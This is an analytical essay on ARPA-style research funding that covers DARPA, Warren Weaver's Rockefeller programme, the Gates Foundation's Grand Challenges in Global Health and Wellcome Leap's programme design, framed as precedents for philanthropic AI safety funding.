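# Wellcome Leap and other ARPA-style science philanthropies as precedents for AI safety funding

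## The ARPA programme-manager model and why philanthropies copied it

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA, is the arm of the US Department of Defense that pays for research on technologies still far from working. The department created it as ARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and added "Defense" to the name in 1972. DARPA money helped to produce the internet, stealth aircraft and pocket-sized GPS receivers, and several governments and a few private donors have tried to build organisations like it. Most funders of academic science choose among questions that scientists propose, an approach called investigator-initiated research. DARPA instead runs directed programmes, in which it picks the goal, puts one person in charge of reaching it, and pays outside teams to get there by a set date. "ARPA-style" funders work the same way.

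### How a DARPA programme runs

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers spend its budget on contracts with companies, universities and nonprofits, which are called "performers". In 2020 companies did 62% of the work and universities 18%. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) counted about 100 programme managers overseeing a budget of about $3.5 billion. By 2024 the budget was $4.1 billion.

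A programme starts as one manager's idea. The manager comes from a university, a company or a government laboratory for a term of three to five years and, according to DARPA's *Program Managers* page, defines both the challenge and the milestones. A very raw idea may first get a "seedling", a small award that DARPA describes as meant to move it from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". For a full programme, the manager has to persuade the head of a technical office and the agency's director. The pitch needs a testable goal, so that everyone can tell at the end whether the programme succeeded.

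Regina Dugan and Kaigham Gabriel, who ran DARPA under President Obama, give an example in *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs* (2022). In 2010 Dan Wattendorf, a clinical geneticist and programme manager, asked whether injecting people with mRNA, which carries a gene's instructions for making a protein, could produce antibodies at the level a vaccine does. If so, a vaccine against a new disease might take months to develop instead of years. When many scientists told the agency there was no evidence that it would work, Wattendorf answered that there was also no evidence that it wouldn't. DARPA approved the programme, hired Moderna, then a start-up with a handful of staff, and paid other groups to work on delivery and large-scale manufacture at the same time.

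Once the contracts are in place, the manager directs the work mainly through milestones, which are results due by set dates. At each go/no-go decision, the manager uses progress towards the milestones to decide whether to keep funding a performer. The manager can drop a team that has stalled and give its budget to one that is doing better, or to a new project. Dugan and Gabriel say that the team that starts work on a goal may not be the one that reaches it. They also favour short deadlines, pointing out that two idle weeks use up more than 1% of a three-year programme.

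A programme ends after three to five years, and someone else must then develop, buy or use the result. DARPA calls this handover "transition". DARPA's natural customer is the military. A line of work can outlast a single programme, because a promising result can lead to a follow-on programme under a later manager. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (2020) credits this point to William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta, two scholars of the agency, who speak of "multigenerational programs".

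At the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, programme managers generally inherit existing programmes, have to put proposals before peer-review panels of scientists, and choose mainly by the panels' rankings. A DARPA manager may consult such a panel but does not need it to rank proposals. A strange idea with one passionate supporter and nine doubters will usually rank badly, but a DARPA manager can fund it anyway, though the same freedom also lets managers fund nonsense.

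DARPA has funded some bad ideas. In the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service, it supported research on telepathy for espionage. It also paid for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam, which its own director called a "damn fool" project. More reasonable projects have failed too, including a hypersonic test vehicle that exploded nine minutes into a thirty-minute flight in 2011. Critics also complain that constant turnover leaves the agency with little institutional memory, so managers repeat old work, and that managers who recruit their own successors keep drawing on the same circle of researchers, mostly men.

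The ARPA model's success rate is less clear than its admirers suggest. According to DARPA's *Our Research* page, as archived in 2016, the agency runs roughly 250 programmes at a time, and they last three to five years on average, so about 60 end each year. Dugan and Gabriel list seven triumphs from six decades. The argument for running the agency this way is that one success like the internet may well make up for many failures like the mechanical elephant, but that depends on having a large portfolio. A foundation that can afford only six programmes can't count on one of them succeeding on that scale.

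There is also disagreement about who deserves the credit for ARPA's famous early successes. Eric Gilliam, who writes FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, argues that they depended on exceptional contractors. Bolt, Beranek & Newman, the firm that built the ARPAnet, forerunner of the internet, combined academic ambition with a willingness to build things for paying customers. Gilliam is raising money to start more firms of that kind, so he has an interest in the conclusion. Even so, a philanthropy that hires a brilliant manager could be disappointed if it assumes that the right teams already exist.

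### Pasteur's quadrant

DARPA-style programmes suit problems in what is usually called Pasteur's quadrant, a term from the political scientist Donald Stokes's 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*. Stokes sorted research into four quadrants by whether it seeks basic understanding and whether it has a use in view. The physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted to know how atoms work and had no product in mind, represents understanding alone. Thomas Edison represents use alone. Louis Pasteur represents research that does both, because he was trying to stop disease and spoilage and had to found much of microbiology to do it.

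Both halves of the box's description matter to a funder. If the science already existed, an ordinary engineering contract would be enough. If no use were in view, the manager would have no basis for preferring one team to another, and peer review would probably judge the science better. Wellcome Leap, the health research funder that Dugan now heads, sets tight deadlines because, it says, opportunities of this kind are perishable and "either the problem shifts or the science does".

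### The argument for a philanthropic ARPA

Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, put up $300 million in 2018 to start Wellcome Leap and later added $335 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Why One of the Largest Health Funders Launched a Spinoff Research Organization*. Wellcome Leap, which is separate from the charity, began work in 2020 under Dugan, with Gabriel on the leadership team. In 2022 the two publicly explained why a donor should set up such an organization.

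They argue that governments are constrained by election cycles and that companies cannot pay for health research that promises no financial return, while a philanthropy has neither problem and can move quickly. They also argue that the threats that concern them, above all pandemics, cross borders, while governments spend most of their research money at home. This is true of DARPA, whose own accounts show that foreign performers did just 1% of its work in 2020. Wellcome Leap can hire anyone, and its first call drew proposals from 21 countries.

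Dugan and Gabriel prefer contracts to grants because a contract lets both sides try something for a year and then, if it hasn't worked, "shake hands and part ways". They think this also saves the effort of perfecting a decision at the proposal stage. A public agency has less room than a philanthropy to fund work that might fail. DARPA's director cancelled the mechanical elephant project before Congress could look into it, which suggests that elected officials don't take such failures calmly.

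These are good reasons to try the model, but in 2022 they were no more than that, because none of Wellcome Leap's programmes had yet run its full three years and nearly all the evidence in the essay comes from DARPA. Some of that evidence is also stated generously. Dugan and Gabriel say the mRNA vaccine was "seeded" at DARPA, in a programme they had approved themselves, whereas DARPA describes its role as "early investments" in the technology.

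Bonvillian, a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who contributed a chapter to *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, was sympathetic to philanthropies adopting the model in *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, a set of replies in the journal Issues in Science and Technology. This was largely because the government copies had a mixed record. ARPA-E, for energy, and IARPA, for the intelligence agencies, had done well, but HSARPA, the version inside the Department of Homeland Security, had not. It started with a strong staff that included former DARPA programme managers, but the department's leadership never let it operate independently. Other countries had similar trouble when they placed an ARPA inside an established agency. Governments also dislike explaining to taxpayers why an expensive gamble failed.

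HSARPA is the most useful case in the exchange because it had the right people and design but still failed. A foundation's trustees can stifle a programme as thoroughly as a cabinet department can, so Wellcome's decision to make Leap a separate organisation looks sensible.

Bonvillian worried about philanthropy's scale, since DARPA spent $3.8 billion a year at the time. But he also pointed out that ARPA-E had spurred important progress on about a tenth of that, and that foundations had begun to pool their money. A tenth of DARPA's budget is still some $380 million a year, so Wellcome's whole commitment to Leap would fund an agency of ARPA-E's size for less than two years. Philanthropy as a whole also spends less on research than the government. Nonprofit funders gave American universities $7.3 billion for research in a year, compared with $43.8 billion from the federal government, according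 to figures in Conn (2025). In another reply, a former Google executive asked who would buy the results without a Pentagon.

Independence also has critics. A year before Dugan and Gabriel's essay, Issues in Science and Technology published *Is Science Philanthropy Too Cautious?*, a letter in which an Arizona State University professor asked why philanthropies had not built a DARPA for biomedicine long ago. He observed that most of them back scientists whom government grants have already made into stars, which suggests that freedom to take risks does not guarantee that philanthropies will take them. CSPO's *Can Philanthropy Save Public Science?* reports an opposite objection from Jane Flegal, who holds that philanthropy on a very large scale amounts to governance without legitimacy or accountability. Voters can make a public agency timid, but through their representatives they can also stop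 its programmes, and nobody outside a private foundation has that power over the foundation's work. In 2003, for example, Congress restricted Total Information Awareness, a DARPA plan to search a huge database for signs of terrorism, because it might harm Americans' privacy.

### Warren Weaver and the trouble with hindsight

Philanthropists had tried directing science well before DARPA existed. Enthusiasts most often cite Warren Weaver, a mathematician who took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. Weaver believed that the instruments of physics and chemistry could transform biology. According to FreakTakes, he put about 80% of the division's budget into that one idea for some two decades before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. He named the field molecular biology in 1938. By Gilliam's count, winners of 15 of the 18 Nobel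 Prizes awarded for molecular biology by 1965 had received Rockefeller money, on average about twenty years earlier.

Weaver resembled a programme manager in important ways. The historian Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science* (1976), describes how the foundation had earlier given universities lump sums for buildings and endowments and left the choices to them. Weaver instead looked for people and projects to fund. Weaver came to favour grants of around $6,700 a year, usually for three years, for planned work that often brought physical scientists and biologists together. There were 39 such grants by the end of 1934. Once government and industry began funding molecular biology on a larger scale, Weaver planned the foundation's exit and moved on to agriculture, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. But the grants had no measurable goal, go/no-go decision or deadline, so this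 was directed research but not ARPA-style.

When the foundation's trustees reviewed the programme in 1934, they consulted Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research. Flexner feared that the foundation's money would tempt scientists away from the questions that interested them, and thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to dominate research in biology. Another adviser, Henry Dakin, asked for "less plan" and more opportunism. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led the review, overruled them and protected Weaver for years afterwards. Together with the history of HSARPA, this strongly suggests that a programme manager's freedom depends on their immediate superior.

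Weaver's success is real, but it is weak evidence for his method, since people study him because molecular biology turned out so well. A fair test would count every foundation officer who bet heavily on one field, including those whose fields came to little and whom nobody now writes about. The Nobel figures have a similar flaw. The big foundations were the most important patrons of academic science in America before the Second World War, and Weaver set out to fund the best people, so he would have funded many future laureates even if the money had made little difference to their work.

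Kohler's archival history also undermines the idea that the programme was the work of one bold person. Weaver's first plan, in 1932, covered mathematics, the earth and atmosphere, genetics and psychology. The foundation's president, Max Mason, struck out most of it, the trustees then dropped earth science, and the Depression forced many of the remaining cuts. Weaver's predecessor, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, had leaned towards forestry and agriculture before resigning in 1931. Kohler calls the choice of field "a matter of historical contingency". In 1934 Weaver pitched the trustees on rational control over sex, cures for glandular disorders and a genetics good enough to breed "superior men", not on the structure of DNA.

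Even the lesson Gilliam draws, to specialise in an extremely young field, only partly fits the record. Weaver considered biophysics, which really was young, an "orphan subject", and the foundation declined to build it up. Most of the money went to biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had laboratories, recruits and results. Combining them with physics was new. Gilliam answers the charge of luck by pointing out that Weaver went on to back the crop research behind the Green Revolution and recognised the importance of computing early. That makes pure luck less likely, but it gives a donor little help in recognising the next Weaver beforehand.

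### Six funders, and why AI safety donors study them

A better test would cover several organisations that direct research, and include their failures. Two of them set out to copy ARPA. Wellcome Leap is the closest copy, with programme managers, contracts and three-year programmes in health. Speculative Technologies, a small American nonprofit, runs ARPA-style research programmes and trains people to manage them. The others direct research by different means. The Gates Foundation, best known for its work on global health, listed scientific obstacles and paid teams to remove them. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, endowed by a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, gives its science initiatives a fixed end date. The Simons Foundation, founded by the mathematician and investor Jim Simons and Marilyn Simons, chooses a broad question and lets groups of leading scientists direct the work. Schmidt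 Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, runs a programme on AI safety.

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent them from causing serious harm. Much of it belongs in Pasteur's quadrant, because the use is urgent and the basic understanding is missing. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, also release new ones faster than an ordinary grant cycle can follow. Donors to the field may soon have far more to spend. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize for ideas on how the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could use what might be hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI go well. Nan Ransohoff, who runs the climate programme at the payments company Stripe, calculated that $50 billion a year from AI donors would equal about six Gates Foundations,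 a comparison FreakTakes repeats. It would also exceed what the federal government pays American universities for research in a year. The $50 billion is hypothetical and no one has pledged it to safety, but a small fraction of it would lift the limit on scale that worried Bonvillian. The field would still need to find programme managers and decide what they should aim at.

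## Setting the goal: the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges in Global Health

The Gates Foundation asked the world's scientists what its goals should be, whereas a DARPA programme manager sets a goal more or less alone and then has to convince a director. Bill Gates announced Grand Challenges in Global Health at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2003, with $200 million in funding. The programme was modelled on the list of unsolved problems that the mathematician David Hilbert presented in 1900, which mathematicians worked on for decades. The foundation reasoned that if somebody named the obstacles to fighting the diseases of poor countries just as precisely, good scientists would come and remove them.

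### From 1,048 ideas to 14 challenges

*Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus, Klausner, Zerhouni and colleagues, 2003) describes how a board of 20 scientists and public health experts from 13 countries, chaired by the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Harold Varmus, turned this idea into a list. The board struggled at first to define a grand challenge. It wanted something narrower than a "big problem" such as HIV or malnutrition, so it asked for one scientific or technical advance that would remove a "critical barrier" to solving an important health problem. Anyone proposing a challenge also had to describe the path the advance would open up. This rule excluded exploratory research, and the board also excluded general capacity-building, such as new laboratories in poor countries.

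Between May and July 2003, scientists in 75 countries sent in 1,048 ideas. The board's executive committee merged similar ones, and at a two-day meeting in August at least two members presented each candidate to the rest. Members asked whether the obstacle was distinct, whether others were already working on it, and whether poorer places could use the result. The board made all its decisions by consensus.

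The board settled on 14 challenges, grouped under seven goals. They included preparing vaccines that do not need refrigeration, finding a genetic way to "deplete or incapacitate" disease-carrying insects, and putting a full range of nutrients into a single staple crop. Most of the challenges concerned infectious disease, partly because that is where the gap between rich and poor countries is widest. Varmus and colleagues also admit that scientists know what causes infections and so find the obstacles easier to picture. A board that asks for a clear path past a clear obstacle will tend to pick problems that scientists already partly understand.

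The foundation then invited proposals for grants of up to $20 million over five years and received more than 1,500. Staff, board members and outside experts screened short letters of intent, and specialist groups reviewed the full applications. This process was much closer to ordinary peer review than to DARPA's way of choosing teams. Gates told the World Health Organization's annual assembly that the response had persuaded the foundation to raise its commitment to $450 million (Gates, 2005, *2005 World Health Assembly*).

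Grand Challenges in Global Health announced its winners in June 2005, almost two and a half years after Davos. That wait was about half the length of the grants. Its *Background on the Initiative and Research Projects* lists 43 projects with collaborators in 33 countries, although the foundation later counted 44. Wellcome added $27.1 million and Canada's health research agency $4.5 million. The grants ranged from $662,000, for a nasal hepatitis B vaccine, to $20 million, for drugs against dormant tuberculosis. Some of the amounts depended on teams meeting milestones.

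### The results in 2010 and 2014

At the end of the five years, the foundation brought the scientists to Seattle to review the results. "We were naïve when we began," Gates told Donald McNeil of the New York Times, whose report the Deccan Herald reprinted. Gates had expected several heat-stable vaccines by 2010, and now doubted that there would be even one by 2015. He gave the programme an A for drawing attention to the ways science might save lives, but he had expected some projects to be saving lives already.

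Gates estimated that up to two-thirds of the grants had not been renewed or might not be, though not always because the research had failed. Rafi Ahmed, an immunologist at Emory University, lost his grant because drug companies were offering him money for his work on why immune cells become exhausted during long infections. Other grants ended because the science had failed, because of politics, or because the foundation had changed its mind about the goal.

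*Gates Foundation scales back 'grand' plan for global health* (Doughton, 2010) quotes Tachi Yamada, the foundation's head of global health, as saying of the early days, "We were giving away money as fast as we could." Steven Buchsbaum, a deputy director at the foundation, told Doughton that the vast majority of projects had added to scientific knowledge and that about a fifth were on a fairly clear path to improving health. Gates had said at the start that he expected no more than a fifth to succeed.

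At the tenth anniversary in 2014, Gates called himself or the foundation naive four times. By then the foundation had spent $1 billion on Grand Challenges of all kinds, and according to HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates’ ‘Grand Challenges’*, none of the projects had yet contributed much to saving lives. Gates had been about right on how many projects would work, but had badly underestimated how long they would take. Gates (2014), in *How can philanthropy transform medicine?*, wrote that getting from a proven idea to a product in use was "even slower and harder than I thought", and hoped that 20% of the first projects would be in use within another five years.

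Varmus used the anniversary to ask for a critical evaluation. "Was the program actually a success?" he said. "We don't know." The nearest thing to an answer came from inside the foundation, in Buchsbaum's *How Do We Measure the Value of Grand Challenges?* (2014), which sorted the 44 original projects by colour. Nine were green, meaning they were on their way to becoming products. Ten were yellow, meaning they had supplied tools or knowledge that other products needed. The remaining 25 (57%) were red.

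Buchsbaum regarded this as a reasonably independent measure, since the foundation tries to pick ideas for development on their merits, whatever their source. But the foundation does the picking, so a project could be rated red because the foundation had lost interest in the disease. Six months later, *How Do We Measure The Impact of Grand Challenges* (Buchsbaum, 2015) put the combined share of green and yellow projects in the first batch at 38%, down from 43%, and did not explain the change. The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Retrospective (2005-2015)* (2016) gives useful, detailed accounts of projects, but it is a commissioned history and covers only 14 of the 44.

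### A mosquito, a measles powder and a drug that never came

The most successful project so far began with a plan that failed. Scott O'Neill, a biologist at the University of Queensland in Australia, won $6.7 million to stop mosquitoes from spreading dengue, a virus that can cause severe fever. The virus has to develop inside a mosquito before the insect can pass it on, so a mosquito that dies young enough cannot spread it. O'Neill planned to infect mosquitoes with a strain of Wolbachia, a bacterium common in insects, that shortens the lives of fruit flies. Mothers pass Wolbachia to their offspring, and uninfected females that mate with infected males have no offspring, so the infection spreads through a population on its own.

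The Gates Foundation's *Modifying Mosquito Population Age Structure to Eliminate Dengue Transmission* (2016) describes how a graduate student, Connor McMeniman, injected 10,000 mosquito embryos over two years before the Wolbachia strain took hold. It cut the mosquitoes' lifespan from 61 days to 27. Meanwhile, O'Neill's laboratory unexpectedly found that flies carrying Wolbachia survived a virus that normally killed them. In late 2008, with the grant about to run out, the team found that the bacterium also stopped dengue from multiplying in mosquitoes.

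This discovery saved the project, because the life-shortening strain spread quickly outdoors and then faded. A milder strain, which blocks the virus without affecting the mosquito's lifespan, lasted. The team first released it in 2011 in two small towns near Cairns, after Australia's national science agency had assessed 50 possible hazards and O'Neill's staff had spent months talking to residents. By that September, 98% of the local dengue-carrying mosquitoes had it.

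It took much longer to prove that this protects people. The World Mosquito Program, which grew out of O'Neill's project, reports in *World Mosquito Day 2025* (2025) that a three-year randomised trial in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta found 77% fewer dengue cases where it had released the mosquitoes. In November 2026 researchers presented a second large trial, from the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte. They followed almost 6,000 schoolchildren from 2020 to 2024 and routinely tested their blood, whether or not they felt ill. Davis (2026) reports in *Results From Brazilian Trial Build Strong Case for Widespread Deployment* that 4% of tests were positive for mosquito-borne infections in areas with the mosquitoes, compared with 14% in areas without them. The method was 68.5% effective against dengue.

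The project is now well past the research stage. A factory in Curitiba, Brazil, can produce about five billion mosquito eggs a year, initially for the Ministry of Health alone, according to the World Mosquito Program's *World's Largest Wolbachia Biofactory Opens in Brazil*. Wellcome's *World Mosquito Program* reports that the method is used in 15 countries.

Robert Sievers, a chemist at the University of Colorado, won $19.5 million to turn the measles vaccine into a dry powder that a child could inhale. His first sugar coating didn't work, and neither did his first inhaler, which he had modelled on a goose call. He replaced both and had the powder by 2010, but the foundation then stopped paying. Buchsbaum told Doughton that measles was no longer a high priority and that an Indian manufacturer might take on the vaccine.

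Every team working on heat-stable vaccines faced a more basic problem. The foundation and others were already spending billions of dollars to improve the distribution of a dozen refrigerated vaccines. One or two vaccines that didn't need a refrigerator were of little use to a clinic that still needed one for the rest. Eight of the 2005 grants, worth about $53 million, were for vaccines that needed no refrigeration or no needles. Buchsbaum reported in 2014 that few of the projects meant to produce needle-free, heat-stable vaccines were heading towards development.

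The largest grant, $20 million for tuberculosis, produced no drug. Douglas Young of Imperial College London and collaborators in several countries set out to cure the silent infections that then affected nearly a third of the world's people. Their work instead improved scientists' understanding of the disease. Scientists had thought of tuberculosis as either active or dormant, and after this work they came to see a wide range of states in between. Buchsbaum rated the project yellow because people developing drugs and vaccines now build on it. The team received no further money from the foundation.

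### Why the dates were wrong

Some of the science was too hard to complete in five years. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the California Institute of Technology, proposed reprogramming people's stem cells to make antibodies against HIV. A foundation document later called the approach "too difficult", and the team switched to putting antibody genes into muscle. But scientific difficulty explains less of the delay than one might expect, because Sievers reached his main scientific goal during the grant and O'Neill's laboratory made its crucial discovery about four years after the award.

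The stages after the laboratory were slower. O'Neill's project took about 17 more years to get from that discovery to the Curitiba factory, through field releases, permissions, trials and manufacturing. McNeil's report gives other reasons for delay. Higher ethical standards had made trials in poor countries slower and more expensive, some governments had no regulator able to approve a new technology, and environmental groups opposed field trials of genetically modified cassava in Nigeria and Uganda. Scientists at the 2010 meeting also remarked that Gates came from software, where computing power keeps doubling, and that biology doesn't advance that way.

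The foundation made a separate mistake with delivery, where it sometimes asked for the wrong thing. Gates gives the example of a later challenge, in which the foundation asked for a cheap machine that could diagnose several diseases in a clinic with a few hours of electricity a day. Several teams had working prototypes by 2014. By then, Gates was asking how much a quick diagnosis helps a patient who can't get treatment, and whether the health benefit would justify development costs of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. It would have been better to ask these questions before anyone built a prototype.

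The foundation had seen the danger. The board asked in 2003 whether poor countries could use each advance, and Gates told the World Health Assembly in May 2005, a month before the foundation published the list of grants, that delivery "should never be an afterthought". Even so, Buchsbaum concluded in 2014 that the fault lay with the foundation's call for heat-stable, needle-free vaccines, not with the scientists who responded to it. In his view, the call had focused on the scientific barriers and considered too few of the regulatory and commercial ones.

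So a board has to make delivery part of the goal, not just discuss it when choosing one. If the foundation had asked for a way to give children at a clinic without reliable electricity every vaccine they are due, better refrigerators could have competed with heat-stable vaccines, and would probably have won. But such a goal starts to look like the "big problems" the board had ruled out, and no single laboratory can take it on.

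### Five steps at 70%

Well-informed people can be this wrong when a goal depends on several steps, even if they judge each step correctly. Consider a hypothetical goal that requires five steps: a laboratory result, a working product, a successful trial, affordable manufacture, and adoption by health services. If each step has a 70% chance of success regardless of the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7^5, or about 17%. A funder could rightly think each step likely to succeed and still be disappointed about five times out of six. For even odds overall, each step would need a chance of about 87%.

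One answer is to fund many projects. Out of 44 projects like this, about seven should succeed, not far from the nine that Buchsbaum marked green, although those nine were still unfinished. With only six projects, there is a one-in-three chance that none succeeds.

That calculation assumes that the projects fail independently, and the vaccine projects didn't. If eight teams face the same five steps and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 77%. But the teams share the last step, because either clinics have a use for a heat-stable vaccine or they don't. That lowers the chance to about 62%, and no number of extra teams can raise it above 70%, the chance that the last step succeeds. A funder would do better to investigate that step first, which also costs much less than paying eight laboratories.

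The promised date is even more sensitive. If work starts in mid-2005 and each step takes a year, the result arrives in 2010, which is roughly what Gates had hoped for. Every extra year per step adds five years to the total. If the team can repeat a failed step until it works, then at 70% each step takes about 1.4 attempts on average, and the date moves again:

| Years per attempt at each step | Date if no step fails | Average date if the team repeats failed steps |
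|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010 | 2012 |
| 2 | 2015 | 2019 |
| 3 | 2020 | 2026 |

Small errors in planning each step therefore add up to a decade's delay. Running steps side by side, as DARPA did in its mRNA programme, shortens the wait, but money spent on later steps is wasted if an early one fails.

### Birn's objection

Anne-Emanuelle Birn, a public health scholar at the University of Toronto, argued in The Lancet in 2005 that the foundation was wrong to look for technical advances. VUMC News, published by Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where one of the grant winners worked, quotes her complaint that the programme treated health as "the product of technical interventions divorced from economic, social and political contexts".

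Birn's argument begins with England and Wales, where death rates had fallen a long way before doctors had much to offer. Historians still disagree about how much better food, sanitation and politics each contributed. In Uruguay, infant mortality stayed level for almost four decades while officials tried one health measure after another, and fell steeply only after the country introduced family allowances in 1943. Birn also pointed out that existing methods could already prevent most deaths in poor countries.

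She then went through the challenges. Vaccines that need no refrigeration would help villages without electricity, but electricity would also keep food fresh and let children study after dark, so she asked why not pay for both. A single crop with every nutrient would not feed people who could not afford food, and the Irish famine of the 1840s had shown the danger of depending on one plant. Birn suggested other challenges, such as creating a system of food subsidies and income support, and seriously studying the poorer societies that had achieved good health.

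Gates answered critics of this sort at the World Health Assembly two months later, without naming any of them. He said the world had eliminated smallpox without first ending poverty, and that better health itself reduces poverty because healthy people learn and earn more and have smaller families. He could also point to the foundation's spending on delivery. Its vaccine alliance, GAVI, had by his account brought basic vaccines to four million more children in five years. Grand Challenges was a small part of the foundation's work. The original grants came to about $90 million a year, less than 5% of what the foundation was spending annually by 2010.

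The dengue trials support Gates. In Belo Horizonte, researchers changed the mosquitoes without addressing the city's poverty, and infections fell by more than two-thirds. The refrigerators support Birn up to a point, since the foundation in effect paid for both approaches and the refrigerators made the more clever one unnecessary. Birn's historical evidence is suggestive but hard to use because, as she acknowledged, the effects of medicine are almost impossible to separate from those of income, education and politics when all of them improved together.

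David McCoy, a public health doctor at Queen Mary University of London, made a narrower objection that has held up better. He told Doughton in 2014 that the main harm lay in the opportunity cost of always looking for new solutions "rather than tackling the barriers to existing solutions". The best early result from the wider Grand Challenges family fits his objection. USAID, the US government's aid agency, had copied the programme and estimated that an antiseptic gel for newborns' umbilical cords had already saved 5,000 lives in Nepal. Researchers already knew that the antiseptic worked, and the grant paid to take it nationwide. Buchsbaum was unsure how much credit to claim, since Nepal might have done the same a few years later without the money.

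### Smaller grants and different goals

The foundation had started to change course before the first grants ended. In 2008 it introduced Grand Challenges Explorations, which gives around $100,000 each to many researchers and offers more to those whose ideas seem to be working. Buchsbaum told Doughton that large multi-year commitments had made it hard for the foundation to change direction or take up new approaches. Gates joked to McNeil that "you get a hundred grand if you even pretend you can cure AIDS", but his point was that a scientist could add a risky idea to work that someone else already funded, and that the sum buys a lot in a poor country.

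Explorations funds about 3% of the ideas it receives. Buchsbaum argues that the rejected ideas have some value too. In a survey of unsuccessful applicants, 43% said they had come up with their idea in response to the challenge, and 8% said they had found money for it elsewhere. Both figures are self-reported, and 8% is a small share.

Small grants limit the money lost when the first step fails, but they do nothing about the other four. By 2014, none of the Explorations projects had yet succeeded either. The foundation had also paid for high-tech toilets, but when several were installed in the Indian city of Raichur, at about $8,000 each, residents refused to use them. The foundation responded that mass production would lower the price and that private companies would look after the toilets for a small fee. Some of the original scientists also thought the change had drawbacks. Brett Finlay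 of the University of British Columbia had used his $8.7 million to find a possible drug for severe malaria, but had nobody to fund the next stage. David Sherman, who worked on the tuberculosis project, said the big collaborations had produced benefits that would now be lost.

The change in goals may matter more than the change in grant size. By 2014 most new Grand Challenges grants had milestones and a focus on practical impact, and more of them went to scientists in developing countries. Some calls for proposals weren't for new technology. One was for better ways of getting drugs to people with parasitic infections, which is close to what McCoy had been asking for. Wellcome Leap, the foundation's partner in a 2026 programme on stillbirth, goes further and includes numbers in its goals.

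## How Wellcome Leap runs a programme

Wellcome Leap gives one person about $50 million and three years to reach a numerical target. It counts 18 programmes in 36 countries in its first six years, most with budgets of $45 million to $60 million. The First 1,000 Days (1kD), a $45 million programme on how young children's minds develop, is a useful example because its target leaves a lot open despite looking exact.

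### Owned by Wellcome, run by Regina Dugan

Dugan, Leap's chief executive, told Inside Philanthropy that Leap had to be outside the charity because it is very hard to challenge a consensus "from inside the organization that holds the consensus point of view".

Leap is only partly separate from Wellcome. 360Giving's *Wellcome Leap Inc*, an entry in a public database of British grants, describes it as a US nonprofit that Wellcome wholly owns. Leap signs its own contracts and collects its own reports, and Wellcome's *How to complete your Intellectual Property and Commercialisation report* tells universities to leave Leap's money out of what they report to Wellcome. But Wellcome's chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, sits on Leap's board, as two of his predecessors did, and nearly all the early money came from Wellcome. The charity doesn't pick Leap's teams, but it could presumably change the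 board or let the funding run out.

The first award, in September 2020, was $306.9 million, which Wellcome usually rounds to $300 million. It was supposed to last ten years, with the possibility of more after three, but Wellcome added the $335 million after 16 months. In June 2024 it awarded another £465.8 million, to run from November 2024 to November 2030. The earlier money is now listed in the grant record as £498 million, so Wellcome has committed about £964 million in total. In 2022 Wellcome's director expected to give Leap about 5% of the charity's future funding. In 2023/24, Wellcome spent £1.6 billion, of which £132 million, or about 8%, went to Leap.

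Wellcome showed a lot of confidence in an organisation with few finished results. In its text for the 2024 award (360Giving, *Wellcome Leap Inc. Additional Funding to Main Award*), Leap told Wellcome that it had met or exceeded all its goals in three years instead of five. But it had chosen the teams for its first programme only in February 2021, so most of those goals were probably about building the organisation.

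Wellcome's test for Leap is looser than the tests Leap sets for its programmes. Wellcome will count Leap as a success if, by 2030, it has produced "a small number of breakthroughs" that change a field or the way people treat a health problem, in five to ten years instead of the 20 they would otherwise have taken. Wellcome doesn't say how small the number can be, and nobody will be able to observe how long the breakthroughs would have taken without Leap.

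Other donors have since joined. Pivotal, Melinda French Gates's group of organisations, entered a $100 million partnership with Leap in 2025 for research on women's health. Leap and the Gates Foundation are each giving $50 million over three years to a stillbirth programme, described in Wellcome Leap's *UZIMA* (2026). These partnerships make Leap less dependent on its owner, but a partner who cares about one subject also limits what Leap can do with the money.

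### Turning a question into a number

Leap's programmes begin with a "what if" question. Some of the questions already contain a measure. The question for The Missed Vital Sign, for instance, is whether women with heavy menstrual bleeding could get effective treatment in five months instead of five years. The question for 1kD was whether people have been approaching the first three years of a child's development all wrong, which is too vague to test, so somebody had to turn it into a goal. The programme manager (Leap's title is "program director") was Holly Baines, a neuroscientist who had developed programmes at Wellcome.

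The programme concerned executive function, the skills that let a child focus, switch attention and control emotions. According to Wellcome Leap's *1kD*, about 20% of children have poorly developed executive function at age three, and they make up nearly 80% of the adults likely to need social or economic help. Scoop's *University Of Auckland Leads International Study Researching Early Childhood Brain Development* traces the figures to a long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand. Leap thought the problem had become tractable because laboratories could now grow three-dimensional models of brain tissue, artificial neural networks could partly imitate how a brain prunes its connections, and cheap sensors could record babies at home.

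Wellcome Leap set the programme two goals. The first was to develop a model and measuring tools that could predict, before a child's first birthday, the child's executive function at age three with "80% predictive validity". The second was to develop methods that would improve executive function by at least 20% in 80% of children before they turned three.

This is a better kind of goal than the Gates Foundation's call for heat-stable vaccines because it specifies the result for the child and leaves the method open. A food supplement could therefore compete with a screening test or coaching for parents.

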